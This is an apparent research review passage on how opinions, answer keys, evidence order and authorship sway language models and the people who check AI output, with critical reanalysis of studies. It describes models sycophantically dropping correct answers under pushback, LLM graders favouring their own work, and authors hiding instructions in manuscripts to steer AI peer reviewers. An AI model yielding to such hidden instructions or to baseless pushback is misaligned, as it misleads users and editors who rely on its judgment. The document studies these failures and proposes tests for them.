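A model that keeps its answer when a user states an opinion may still change it after a vague objection. When ten of the models were ranked under each kind of pressure, the two rankings were almost unrelated. As with fingerprints, answers shifted most in unclear cases. The share of answers changed by a stated opinion was about 40 percentage points higher on dilemmas where a model's answers varied when researchers asked repeatedly than on dilemmas where it always answered the same way.

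Because the dilemmas had no agreed right answer, Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through a series of steps. When the user stated the opposite view, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 68 to 75 percentage points more often than without pushback, and it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. When its reply to the pushback showed no calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

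Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly recalculated when it met an objection. It showed working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70–91% under four of the six politely worded objections. About 85–94% of those replies with working ended on the correct side. Counting only changed answers would make both models look sycophantic, even though the objections improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic and worsened the other model's.

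Studies may disagree partly because some let models reason before answering and others don't. *Not One Belief* found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the same kind of challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if it can reason before answering. Nine of Huang and Zhang's eleven models ran with extended reasoning switched off or at a minimum, so they might behave differently in ordinary use.

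Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models endorsed a counterargument more often when a user raised it in a follow-up than when they saw both arguments together and had to choose. Models were also more easily persuaded by a rebuttal with detailed reasoning, even when its conclusion was wrong. An operator who needs the model to consider a particular view could therefore present it as one of two unattributed answers in a new conversation.

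Training a model never to change its answer would be a poor remedy for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer when the user adds no information from correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence. A useful test has to measure both, because a model that ignored everything the user said would get a perfect score if the test measured only the first.

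### A paired test for the operator's opinion

An operator can check whether their remarks are steering a model by running the same evidence with and without them. One run of each is not enough, because a model can give different answers to the same request. In some of the arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers when Huang and Zhang asked again without any pushback. The test therefore needs three runs of each item, each in a new conversation:

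1. The evidence and a neutral question.
2. Exactly the same text again.
3. The same text plus one sentence in which the operator favours the opposite of the answer from run 1.

The effect of the opinion is then

(share of items where run 3 differs from run 1) − (share of items where run 2 differs from run 1).

With a yes-or-no question, every change in run 3 is towards the operator's opinion. If there are more than two possible answers, both shares should count only changes to the answer the operator favoured.

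Suppose a laboratory runs the test on 200 pairs of signatures and knows which pairs match. The numbers here are invented:

| Answer in run 1 | Items | Changed in run 2 (neutral) | Changed in run 3 (opinion) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 8 (5%) | 36 (22.5%) | 17.5 points |
| Wrong | 40 | 8 (20%) | 18 (45%) | 25 points |
| All | 200 | 16 (8%) | 54 (27%) | 19 points |

Without the second neutral run, the laboratory would have attributed all 54 changes to the opinion, although about 16 would probably have happened anyway. Chance also affects the estimate of the opinion's effect. If six items changed in both runs, then 48 changed only with the opinion and 10 only without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 12 to 26 percentage points.

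After seeing the opinion, the model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones, but accuracy still fell from 80% to 71% because it had started with four times as many correct answers as wrong ones. This drop occurred with an operator who always disagreed with the model's first answer and was therefore usually wrong. To estimate the harm in real work, the laboratory would need to test the model with remarks its operators actually make, including correct ones.

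This version tests an opinion in the opening request. To test an objection raised later in the conversation, the laboratory should keep the model's first answer and delete only the objection, as Huang and Zhang did, because the first answer also influences the model's later answers. Huang and Zhang examined cases where the conversation already contained the answer that the model gave less often when asked afresh. If the model had ignored that answer, it would usually have switched to its more common one. It switched about half as often as that when the conversation contained only the verdict, and less than 40% as often when a written rationale was included.

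### A false answer key

A paired design can also reveal anchoring in AI systems that check work. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find the first mistake in each of 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. When the models also received the correct final answer, the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. But there was no sign that having the answer helped them find faulty reasoning in solutions that ended in the right answer.

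The researchers then kept the solutions fixed and changed only the answer that seven of the checkers saw. For 82 faulty solutions, they presented each solution's wrong conclusion as the known correct answer. The share of errors the checkers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer. For 50 sound solutions, a false answer raised the share flagged by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker placed the supposed mistake in an intermediate step. Similarly, the FBI examiner in the Mayfield case found features in the crime-scene print that existed only in the suspect's print.

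Some of this deference was reasonable, since the instructions described the answer as correct. But answer keys can contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues found an incorrect or unphysical reference answer for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. A laboratory that gives a model an answer key should run the check first without the key and then with it, and look at any error that appears only in the second run.

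### Order effects and the impossibility theorems

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested whether the position of an irrelevant number affects how much it anchors a model. They gave 12 models 200 trials each, with questions such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica. A number that was clearly too high or too low appeared in one of eight positions in the text before the question. The anchoring rates they list range from 38% for Mistral Large to 51% for Llama 3 70B, and anchoring weakened when the number appeared later. All the models are from the GPT-4 generation or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

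Wu and colleagues also argue that such biases are mathematically unavoidable. They assume that, when processing each token, a model gives some weight to earlier tokens (attention) and cannot use later ones (causal masking), and that its output depends on position as well as content. From these assumptions they derive three theorems about early information, anchors and the drawbacks of removing order effects.

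Their argument that early information has a built-in advantage relies on a lemma that earlier tokens always receive more total attention than later ones. The proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the earlier ones, which the assumptions do not require. Here is a counterexample with three tokens:

| | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Attention to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
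| From token 1 | 1.0 | – | – |
| From token 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| From token 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total received | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The second token receives more attention than the first, even though this pattern satisfies the lemma's conditions. Without the lemma, the theorem shows only that some reordering changes some output, which follows almost directly from the assumption that position matters. The theorem does not show that early evidence has more influence than late evidence, or that the effect is large enough to notice. Sensitivity to order is also not always a bias, since a model needs it to distinguish "the suspect accused the witness" from "the witness accused the suspect".

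A number placed before a question need not affect the answer, contrary to the theorem on anchoring. A model that answered "yes" to everything would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, yet the number would have no effect on its answers. Attention can bring the number into the model's internal calculations without changing the output. Even when the number does affect the answer, it does not necessarily move the answer towards the anchor.

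The claim about computation is sounder, but it applies only to averaging a model's answers over every possible order of the evidence, which takes 120 runs for five items and about 3.6 million for ten. Sampling orders at random can take far fewer runs. By Wu and colleagues' formula, 100 runs bring the typical error down to at most five percentage points, and 2,500 runs to at most one. A laboratory could also put the evidence in the same order for every case. The order in which an operator submitted it would then make no difference, although the fixed order might still favour some kinds of evidence.

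The theorems don't show whether models outside their assumptions have order effects. Wu and colleagues call for separate study of sparse attention, which lets a token draw on only part of the earlier text, and state-space models, which process sequences differently. Models that read in both directions also fall outside the assumptions because they have no causal masking. Any of these systems could have order effects, so it makes sense to measure them. The paired test can do this if run 3 reverses the order of the evidence instead of adding an opinion.

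Wu and colleagues also tested 289 people. A misleading number influenced them more when it came before the background information than after it, which offers some support for delaying biasing information. Wu and colleagues report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 they predicted from their theory. However, the averages and spreads they give imply an effect of almost 0.8, which would be above that range.

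### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

A document's author can influence a model's judgment too. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) discusses 18 such manuscripts, all posted as preprints. A human reader would not notice the instructions, but a language model given the file's text processes them along with the rest. The hidden instructions are comparable to the edited photographs in police face searches.

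One defence of the practice is that the instructions were traps to expose reviewers who improperly relied on AI, like the odd instructions teachers hide in assignments. Lin rejects this defence because the hidden text consistently served the authors' interests, whereas a trap could have asked for something harmless and easy to recognise. Authors could insert the instructions during review and remove them before publication, so a search of public manuscripts may miss some.

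The attempts do not always work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a test on two rejected papers in which a plain hidden instruction made little difference to the AI review, which was already favourable without it. More careful wording might succeed. Hiding the author's name from the human reviewer would not help, because the instruction is in the file. A journal could instead extract the text the model will receive and compare it with what is visible on the page.

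### Graders that prefer their own work

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models, and sometimes of people. Several studies have found that these graders favour their own output, which could let poor work through. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Graders might favour their own work because they recognise it, or because they understand the task poorly. A model that doesn't know what makes a good chart may draw a bad one and then give it a high mark.

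Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations with another kind of control. When the grader's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with a similarly wrong or inferior answer from another model. If the grader favoured the substitute just as often, authorship could not explain its votes. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some bias remained, and about half of the earlier findings were still statistically significant. They tested mostly older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

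Telling a language model whose work it is grading can change the marks it gives. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then grade one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no prose, so graders could not recognise a writing style. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average marks, but this largely reflected real differences in quality. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own choices highly, as did nearly every other model. The researchers then labelled choices of similar quality as the grader's own or another model's. The "own" label raised marks by 0.29 to 0.57 points, whether or not it was true.

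These results are a good reason to hide authorship, since graders don't need to know who produced a piece of work to judge how good it is. But removing the name may not hide the author. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had chosen a set of story elements 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The graders did not seem to use this signature when there were no labels. Ordinary prose offers more clues, and in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), every model still favoured its own conversations after adjustments for ability and leniency, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model.

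Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the style of the answers being graded. They had five models compare pairs of answers to reading-comprehension questions and looked at cases where the grader's own answer was wrong. Graders were more likely to prefer these wrong answers when they could recognise them as their own. Replacing two words with synonyms made the answers harder to recognise and reduced the preference.

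Mahbub and Feng then had each grader paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's style. They expected the bias to shrink further, but it grew. With no difference in style left, the grader seems to have favoured the answer it agreed with, which was its own. A grader will still tend to approve an answer containing a mistake it would make itself, even when blinding hides who wrote the answer.

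### Fresh runs and copies

Some controls work on a model but not on a person. Nobody can make an examiner forget a confession, and the researchers who retested fingerprint examiners and mammogram readers left weeks or months between rounds. An operator can open a new conversation with a model in seconds, and the model will have no access to the old one unless the software carries over saved notes. The operator can then repeat the judgment as often as needed to see how much the answers vary.

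It is also possible to log exactly what the model received. With a human examiner, a case manager can record which documents the examiner was given, but not what the examiner overheard. A full log would include the evidence, the question, all earlier turns, any documents the software retrieved, standing instructions, the settings and the model version. The log will be incomplete if the company that sells access to the model does not reveal all of the model's standing instructions.

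Starting a new conversation removes a model's earlier answer but may not correct its mistake. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommended that a model review its work in a fresh session, citing research in which 14 open models often missed errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the errors seemed to be someone else's. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found less benefit. Reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided was 28.6% for fresh sessions and 27.1% for the original session, a difference that could easily be chance.

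Copies of one model cannot independently verify each other's answers because they share the same training and parameters. A fresh copy can be blind to the first answer, but it is more like the same examiner looking again than a colleague. Repetition averages out random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time on one question and 90% on another. A majority vote of five fresh runs would be wrong about 16% of the time on the first question and 99% on the second. The near-unanimous vote on the second question would look like strong confirmation.

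Letting later copies see earlier conclusions makes matters worse. In a pilot Song describes, one copy did the work, another verified it and a third directed them. The later stages only confirmed the earlier conclusions when they could see them. Hiding the conclusion may not be enough if the reviewer can still read the reasoning behind it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that visible reasoning misled AI judges in much the same way whether they judged their own answers or acted as external judges.

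A different model is a better second reviewer, though not a fully independent one. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Some of that gain may have come from the second model's ability rather than its independence, because two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also cites Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models, which found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models.

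## People checking AI-written answers, labels and analyses

People still do much of the checking of AI systems' work. They correct labels a system suggests, check whether its statements are true, and decide whether its analyses are fit to publish.

This differs from matching prints or faces because the AI's output is often the thing under review. A fingerprint examiner can study the crime-scene print and record a conclusion before seeing any search result. Somebody checking an AI-written paragraph has to read it, and by then they know the AI's answer. What an organisation can withhold is information about the answer, such as a verdict on whether it is correct, a confidence score, an explanation, or the fact that an AI wrote it. How much it can hide depends on the task:

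| Task | What the reviewer needs | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a label | The source document | The suggested label, until the reviewer enters one |
| Checking a statement | The statement | Another AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning |
| Approving an analysis | The question, data and method | The estimates, until the reviewer approves the method |

### Correcting suggested labels

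An organisation could hide a suggested label completely by having people label each document themselves and letting software compare the answers, but showing the suggestion is meant to save time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people catch mistakes in suggestions they are shown. Each of the 2,784 participants, all in the United States, saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure supposedly extracted from each table by an AI was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task.

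They randomly varied three conditions: whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether anyone who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct figure, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Participants judged about two thirds of those seven suggestions correctly, only somewhat better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting all of them. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules about which emissions count. One table's suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know those rules well, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Hiding the suggestions would not have given participants the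 knowledge of the rules that they lacked.

Having to enter the correct figure made people reject fewer of the suggested labels, both wrong and right. Accuracy was slightly higher in that condition (68% compared with 66%), although a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics found no difference. The accuracy figure is misleading because people accepted more wrong labels. With a system that is usually right, the same reluctance to reject labels would improve accuracy further while still letting more errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct the ones it flags, so that nobody can save effort by accepting a mistake.

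The bonus made no clear difference, and people were not clearly more careful when the first three suggestions were wrong than when they were right. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance on AI into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how reliable it is. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared both kinds at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their raters used a separate fact-checking AI to help check sentences that the company's Gemini chatbot wrote in late 2023 and early 2024.

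The fact-checking system split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. Across 1,918 sentences it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore let the system decide the confident cases and looked for the best way to help people with the rest. They tried nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of about 72 raters. These are the results for two of them on the 280 sentences:

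| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45%* | 69.8% |

*Calculated from the other figures in the row.

The full output helped most when the system was right but did serious harm when it was wrong. Neither on-screen warnings that the output could be misleading nor, in a follow-up test, a bonus for accuracy prevented this harm. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

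These figures also suggest when a verdict is worth showing. Let a be the share of cases in which the system is right. The full output beats the quotes alone if

86a + 45(1 − a) > 79.3a + 64(1 − a),

which is true when a is above about 0.74. The system fell well short of that on the 280 difficult sentences. On sentences where it was more confident, Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller kinds of help beat the quotes, but there the system usually did better still without any human rater.

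The case for showing only evidence is weaker than it appears from the table. With nine kinds of help compared, one could easily look good by chance, and the quotes were not reliably better than the full output. In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice, unaided accuracy on these sentences rose to 74.1% and the quotes no longer helped. The full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The claim that verdicts and confidence scores can hurt accuracy is therefore better supported than the claim that showing only evidence improves it.

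Dividing the work between the system and people held up better. When the system decided the cases it was confident about and a majority vote of unaided raters decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when raters had the quotes. In the later round, accuracy was 90.3% without the quotes and 90.5% with them. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested on, which probably inflates all these results a little. Current models are much stronger than the ones in the study, so people may now outperform them on fewer sentences.

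The evidence can be one-sided even when the AI's verdict is hidden, because the AI still chooses the quotes and may have searched mainly for ones that support its verdict. When the researchers showed raters two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, the raters were right 64.9% of the time, no better than without help. That version had twice as much text as any other, and many raters may have ignored the text.

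### Approving an analysis before seeing the estimates

A researcher who knows which method produces a striking result may find reasons to prefer that method. Hiding the estimates until the researcher has approved the method prevents this, much as sequential unmasking stops a DNA analyst from fitting the interpretation to the suspect. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for AI-assisted social science that enforces this order.

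The system uses language models to propose questions, criticise methods and write drafts, and fixed, reproducible code to prepare the data and calculate the estimates. Before seeing the final estimates, a human researcher has to approve the research question and then the strategy for separating cause from correlation. The researcher then sees the results and decides whether to publish. In the comparison workflow, the same language model wrote its own code for data preparation and estimation, and no human approved anything.

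Each workflow completed 100 runs on four datasets, including a large British health database and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts checked the runs for critical defects, such as an infeasible question, an implausible causal claim or an invented reference. They found such defects in 72% of runs without the gates and fixed code, and in 16% of runs with them.

That comparison overstates how much the work improved, because a run that the researcher refused to publish did not count as a failure. The experts judged the causal strategy inadequate in 35% of the 100 gated runs, more than twice the overall failure rate, so at least 19 runs were presumably stopped at a gate. If so, at most 81 got through, and about one in five of those was defective. A fairer comparison is the share of runs with an inadequate causal strategy, which still fell substantially, from 69% without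 the new workflow to 35% with it. The experts were supposed not to know which workflow they were judging, but they would have recognized the new one from any record that ended in a refusal to publish.

A smaller experiment separated the gates from the fixed code, with 20 runs in each condition:

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and estimates | 20% failed | 35% failed |
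| Code written by the language model | 45% failed | 70% failed |

With the fixed code, there were three fewer failures in 20 runs when the gates were used, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was in the same direction with the other kind of code, so the gates probably helped, but part of the benefit again comes from not counting rejected work.

None of this shows that hiding the estimates improved judgment. Zhu and colleagues did not observe how long researchers spent at each gate, what they looked at, or whether different researchers would have made the same decision. They also had no comparison condition in which people could see the estimates when approving the method. In one of their examples, the system studied whether a Chinese health insurance scheme reduced inflammation by comparing rural residents with urban ones. A standard check showed that the two groups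 were diverging before the scheme began, but early AI-written drafts understated this. The researcher rejected the study at the last gate, where the results were visible. The example supports giving a person the power to reject a study, which is a different safeguard from hiding the estimates.

### Who follows the advice

Some reviewers may need more protection than others. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI at least a week before the labelling task. Those with favourable attitudes missed more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

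Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task. Their 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a synthetic image. Each face came with advice supposedly from either an AI or other people, and the advice was right half the time. Participants followed the two sources about equally often. They were about 66% accurate, similar to people in an earlier study who received no advice.

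Participants showed little sign of knowing when to trust the advice. They agreed with 76% of the correct advice and 43% of the wrong advice, which the researchers interpret as strategic use of the advice. But people who ignored the advice and were right 67% of the time would have agreed with 67% of the correct advice and 33% of the wrong advice. The advice therefore seems to have raised agreement by about the same amount whether it was correct (9 percentage points) or wrong (10 points).

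Among people who received AI advice, those with more favourable attitudes to AI did worse at the task. Pearson and colleagues found no such link among people who received human advice, but they did not report a direct test of whether the two groups differed. Doing worse at the task is also not the same as relying more on advice. The paper describes its measure c as a tendency to answer "real", but given how the paper defines hits and false alarms, c measures how readily people agreed with the advice. Attitudes to AI did not predict this agreement, though trust in other people did slightly.

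Organisations should be cautious about using this evidence to choose sceptics as reviewers. More than half of the suggestions that counted in the labelling experiment were wrong, as was half of the advice about faces, and scepticism helps when advice is that poor. The pattern can reverse when advice is more accurate. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2024 face-matching study in which people who viewed an automated system favourably gained more from its help. Testing reviewers on items with known answers would be more informative than asking what they think of AI.

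There is also little evidence that hiding an AI's role in producing work reduces reliance on it. Labelling advice about faces as "AI" did not change, on average, how often people followed it, and the radiologists who did not know whether a first reading came from a person or an AI corrected fewer of its errors.

### Tools that make no recommendation

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (March 2026), Benk and Miller argued that decision tools should help people test hypotheses without telling them the answer. They imagine two forensic analysts searching thousands of digital files for a suspect. One gets a suggested match with highlighted evidence and a high confidence score. The other gets tools for exploring ambiguities and alternative interpretations, but no suggestion. Both identify the same person, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them.

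The argument is that an analyst who sees a recommendation must decide both whether the evidence shows a match and whether to trust the system. Trust in the system affects how much evidence seems enough to declare a match. The analyst may then accept weaker evidence without noticing, and so be less likely to catch the system's false matches. Without a recommendation, the analyst's threshold for declaring a match should stay where it would have been without AI.

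To test this, they gave 290 people in the UK word puzzles in which a set of 16 words might contain a particular theme. Some participants worked alone, and others had one of four kinds of AI help, based on GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. The researchers measured the threshold with c, as in the face-matching experiments (a lower c means less evidence is enough).

| Help | Change in c, compared with no AI |
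|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups. Adding an explanation to the recommendation lowered the threshold most, which fits the fact-checking results, where showing raters reasoning together with a verdict misled them most. Tools for exploring alternatives did little to offset a recommendation that was already on the screen.

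The experiment only modestly supports tools without recommendations. The difference between −0.09 and −0.19 is small enough to be chance. A lower threshold for saying "yes" is also not necessarily worse. People without AI had a c of about 1.16, which is very cautious, so they probably missed many themes that were present, and a lower threshold could have corrected some of those misses. The argument for leaving out recommendations is strongest where false matches do the most harm, as in a search for a suspect.

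Benk and Miller also write that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were laypeople who differed in how much they knew about this kind of puzzle, so the study provides little evidence about forensic analysts.

### Time, fatigue and token answers

Withholding the AI's answer makes people do more of the work themselves. In the puzzle experiment, people took 48.5 seconds per decision with the tools alone and 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. At those speeds, the same staff would make 40% fewer decisions with the tools alone, for no measured gain in accuracy. In the fact-checking study, every kind of help slowed raters down, and showing evidence took longer than several of the other kinds, perhaps because people opened the linked pages.

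Fatigue could make these problems worse over a working day, but the experiments were too short to show it. Beck and colleagues note that ten tables may have been too few for participants to tire and start accepting mistakes. Participants sped up from 71 seconds per table on the first three to 48 seconds on the rest, which could reflect practice or less care.

Another approach is to make the reviewer answer before seeing the AI's verdict. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that this reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed in an experiment with 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

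A version that takes less effort shows the verdict only when it differs from the reviewer's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 people and a system that was right 92.5% of the time. Final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly better than when people saw every verdict from the start. Reviewers who had already answered were less likely to adopt the system's mistakes. In about 2% of decisions, though, the reviewer and the system made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. Software that compares people's labels with an AI's would also miss mistakes they share.

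All these procedures assume that the reviewer's first answer is sincere. A reviewer in a hurry can click "correct" every time to get to the AI's verdict. If the software shows an alert only when the reviewer and the AI disagree, clicking "correct" still reveals the verdict, because no alert means that the AI agrees. The file then records an independent judgment that the reviewer never made.

There is little direct evidence on how often people do this. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that makes users write a tentative answer before it replies, and another that requires prompts of at least 20 words. The second chatbot's designers found that the length requirement alone was easy to get around, so they added a check that rejects prompts repeating the same sentence more than three times. Such a check can catch padding but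 would miss a short, plausible guess.

Items with known answers are a better test of whether a reviewer's first answers are real judgments. If those answers are no more accurate than guesses while the final answers closely match the AI's, the reviewer is probably giving token first answers. An organisation can also discourage token answers by collecting a whole batch of first answers before showing any of the AI's verdicts, or by having someone who never sees the AI's verdict make the first judgment. Using a second person costs more, but that person's only reason to give a token answer would be to finish sooner.

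## What the cases share and a protocol built from them

The eight cases so far differ in who could mislead whom, what stayed hidden and whether researchers knew the right answer:

| Case | Possible influence | What stayed hidden | What researchers measured | Truth known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint searches | Search ranking on examiner | The real ranking | Matches and misses by position | Yes |
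| Offender risk | Case file on assessor | Irrelevant facts, for good or until after scoring | Departures from a risk score | No, the offender was fictional |
| Bullets and cartridge cases | First examiner on verifier | First examiner's conclusion | Disagreements | Not in casework, but in test cases |
| Edited police photographs | Operator on search, search on officer | Nothing | Arrests and discovered mistakes | Only when a mistake came to light |
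| Face matching | System on reviewer | System's result, in some tests until the reviewer answered | Accuracy | Yes |
| Medical images | AI on doctor | AI's output, in some tests until a first reading | Accuracy, cancers found | Yes, in the Swedish trial through follow-up |
| Language models | User on model | User's opinion, in a second run | Changed answers | For arithmetic and physics, not for moral dilemmas |
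| AI-written work | AI on person | Verdicts or estimates | Accuracy, defects | Mostly |

Where nobody knew the truth, as in the Dutch study of real firearms casework, researchers could show that one answer changed another but not that the result got worse. Many of the studies that did count errors used volunteers, planted mistakes or unusually difficult items. The Swedish mammography trial examined real work and checked results against the truth, but it did not test blinding.

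### What decides the procedure

Blinding is possible only if a judge can do the job without the hidden information. A reviewer can compare two faces without seeing the system's score, and can check an AI-written answer without seeing a second AI's verdict on it.

Hiding too much also does harm. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) withheld from AI judges the material that an answer had to respect, such as the constraints in a request. A system that revised its answers using those judges' feedback became worse at both following instructions and answering questions. A checker should therefore see the evidence but not other people's verdicts.

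Hiding only part of an AI's output may achieve little. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The questions included whether an AI model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, people saw a model's three best answers in random order, with a short rationale for each but no ranks or confidence scores. Researchers have proposed similar shuffled lists for fingerprint examiners.

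On questions the AI got wrong when working alone, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the list. In the lie-detection task, when the model's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to conditions at random, so part of the gap may reflect differences between participants.

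The number of correct answers lost by ignoring one judge depends on how accurate each judge is. In the same study, unaided groups were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of items and only the AI on 15.5%, so always relying on either one would lose many correct answers.

Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent. Comparing two right-or-wrong verdicts can't reveal these errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that people and language models tend to make the same errors in forecasting, and that prompting a model to reason differently did not reliably change this. A theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), shows that as a person's information overlaps more with the AI's, combining the two helps over a narrower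 range of AI ability.

### Independent judges instead of an adviser

Organisations usually use AI as an adviser. The system recommends an answer, and a person accepts or rejects it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI system judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, also working without the AI, decides.

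The study combined the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of unaided people in ten existing datasets, which held over 41,000 human decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case on average.

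In three of the datasets, the people who received advice recorded their own answers first, as in sequential unmasking. The tree still beat their final answers by 4.6 to 5.8 points, although the dataset on skin cancer was too small to rule out chance. A first judgment may therefore be more useful when someone else combines it with the AI's than when the person who made it decides whether to revise it.

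People who received advice tended to stick to their own answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Overall, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time.

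If those two differences held elsewhere, the tree would be more accurate whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. But an organisation that employs people mainly to catch the AI's mistakes would catch fewer of them with the tree than with advice, at least if its staff were as stubborn as the people in these datasets.

The tree also depends on people being good at the task, because a second person who is practically guessing can't settle a disagreement. Berger and colleagues made 16 further comparisons with AI advice that came with explanations. The tree was clearly better in 11 and worse in three, all from a test of spotting fake hotel reviews in which unaided people were right 51% of the time.

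A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), used six datasets to compare the tree with a majority vote of three people. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. However, it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets.

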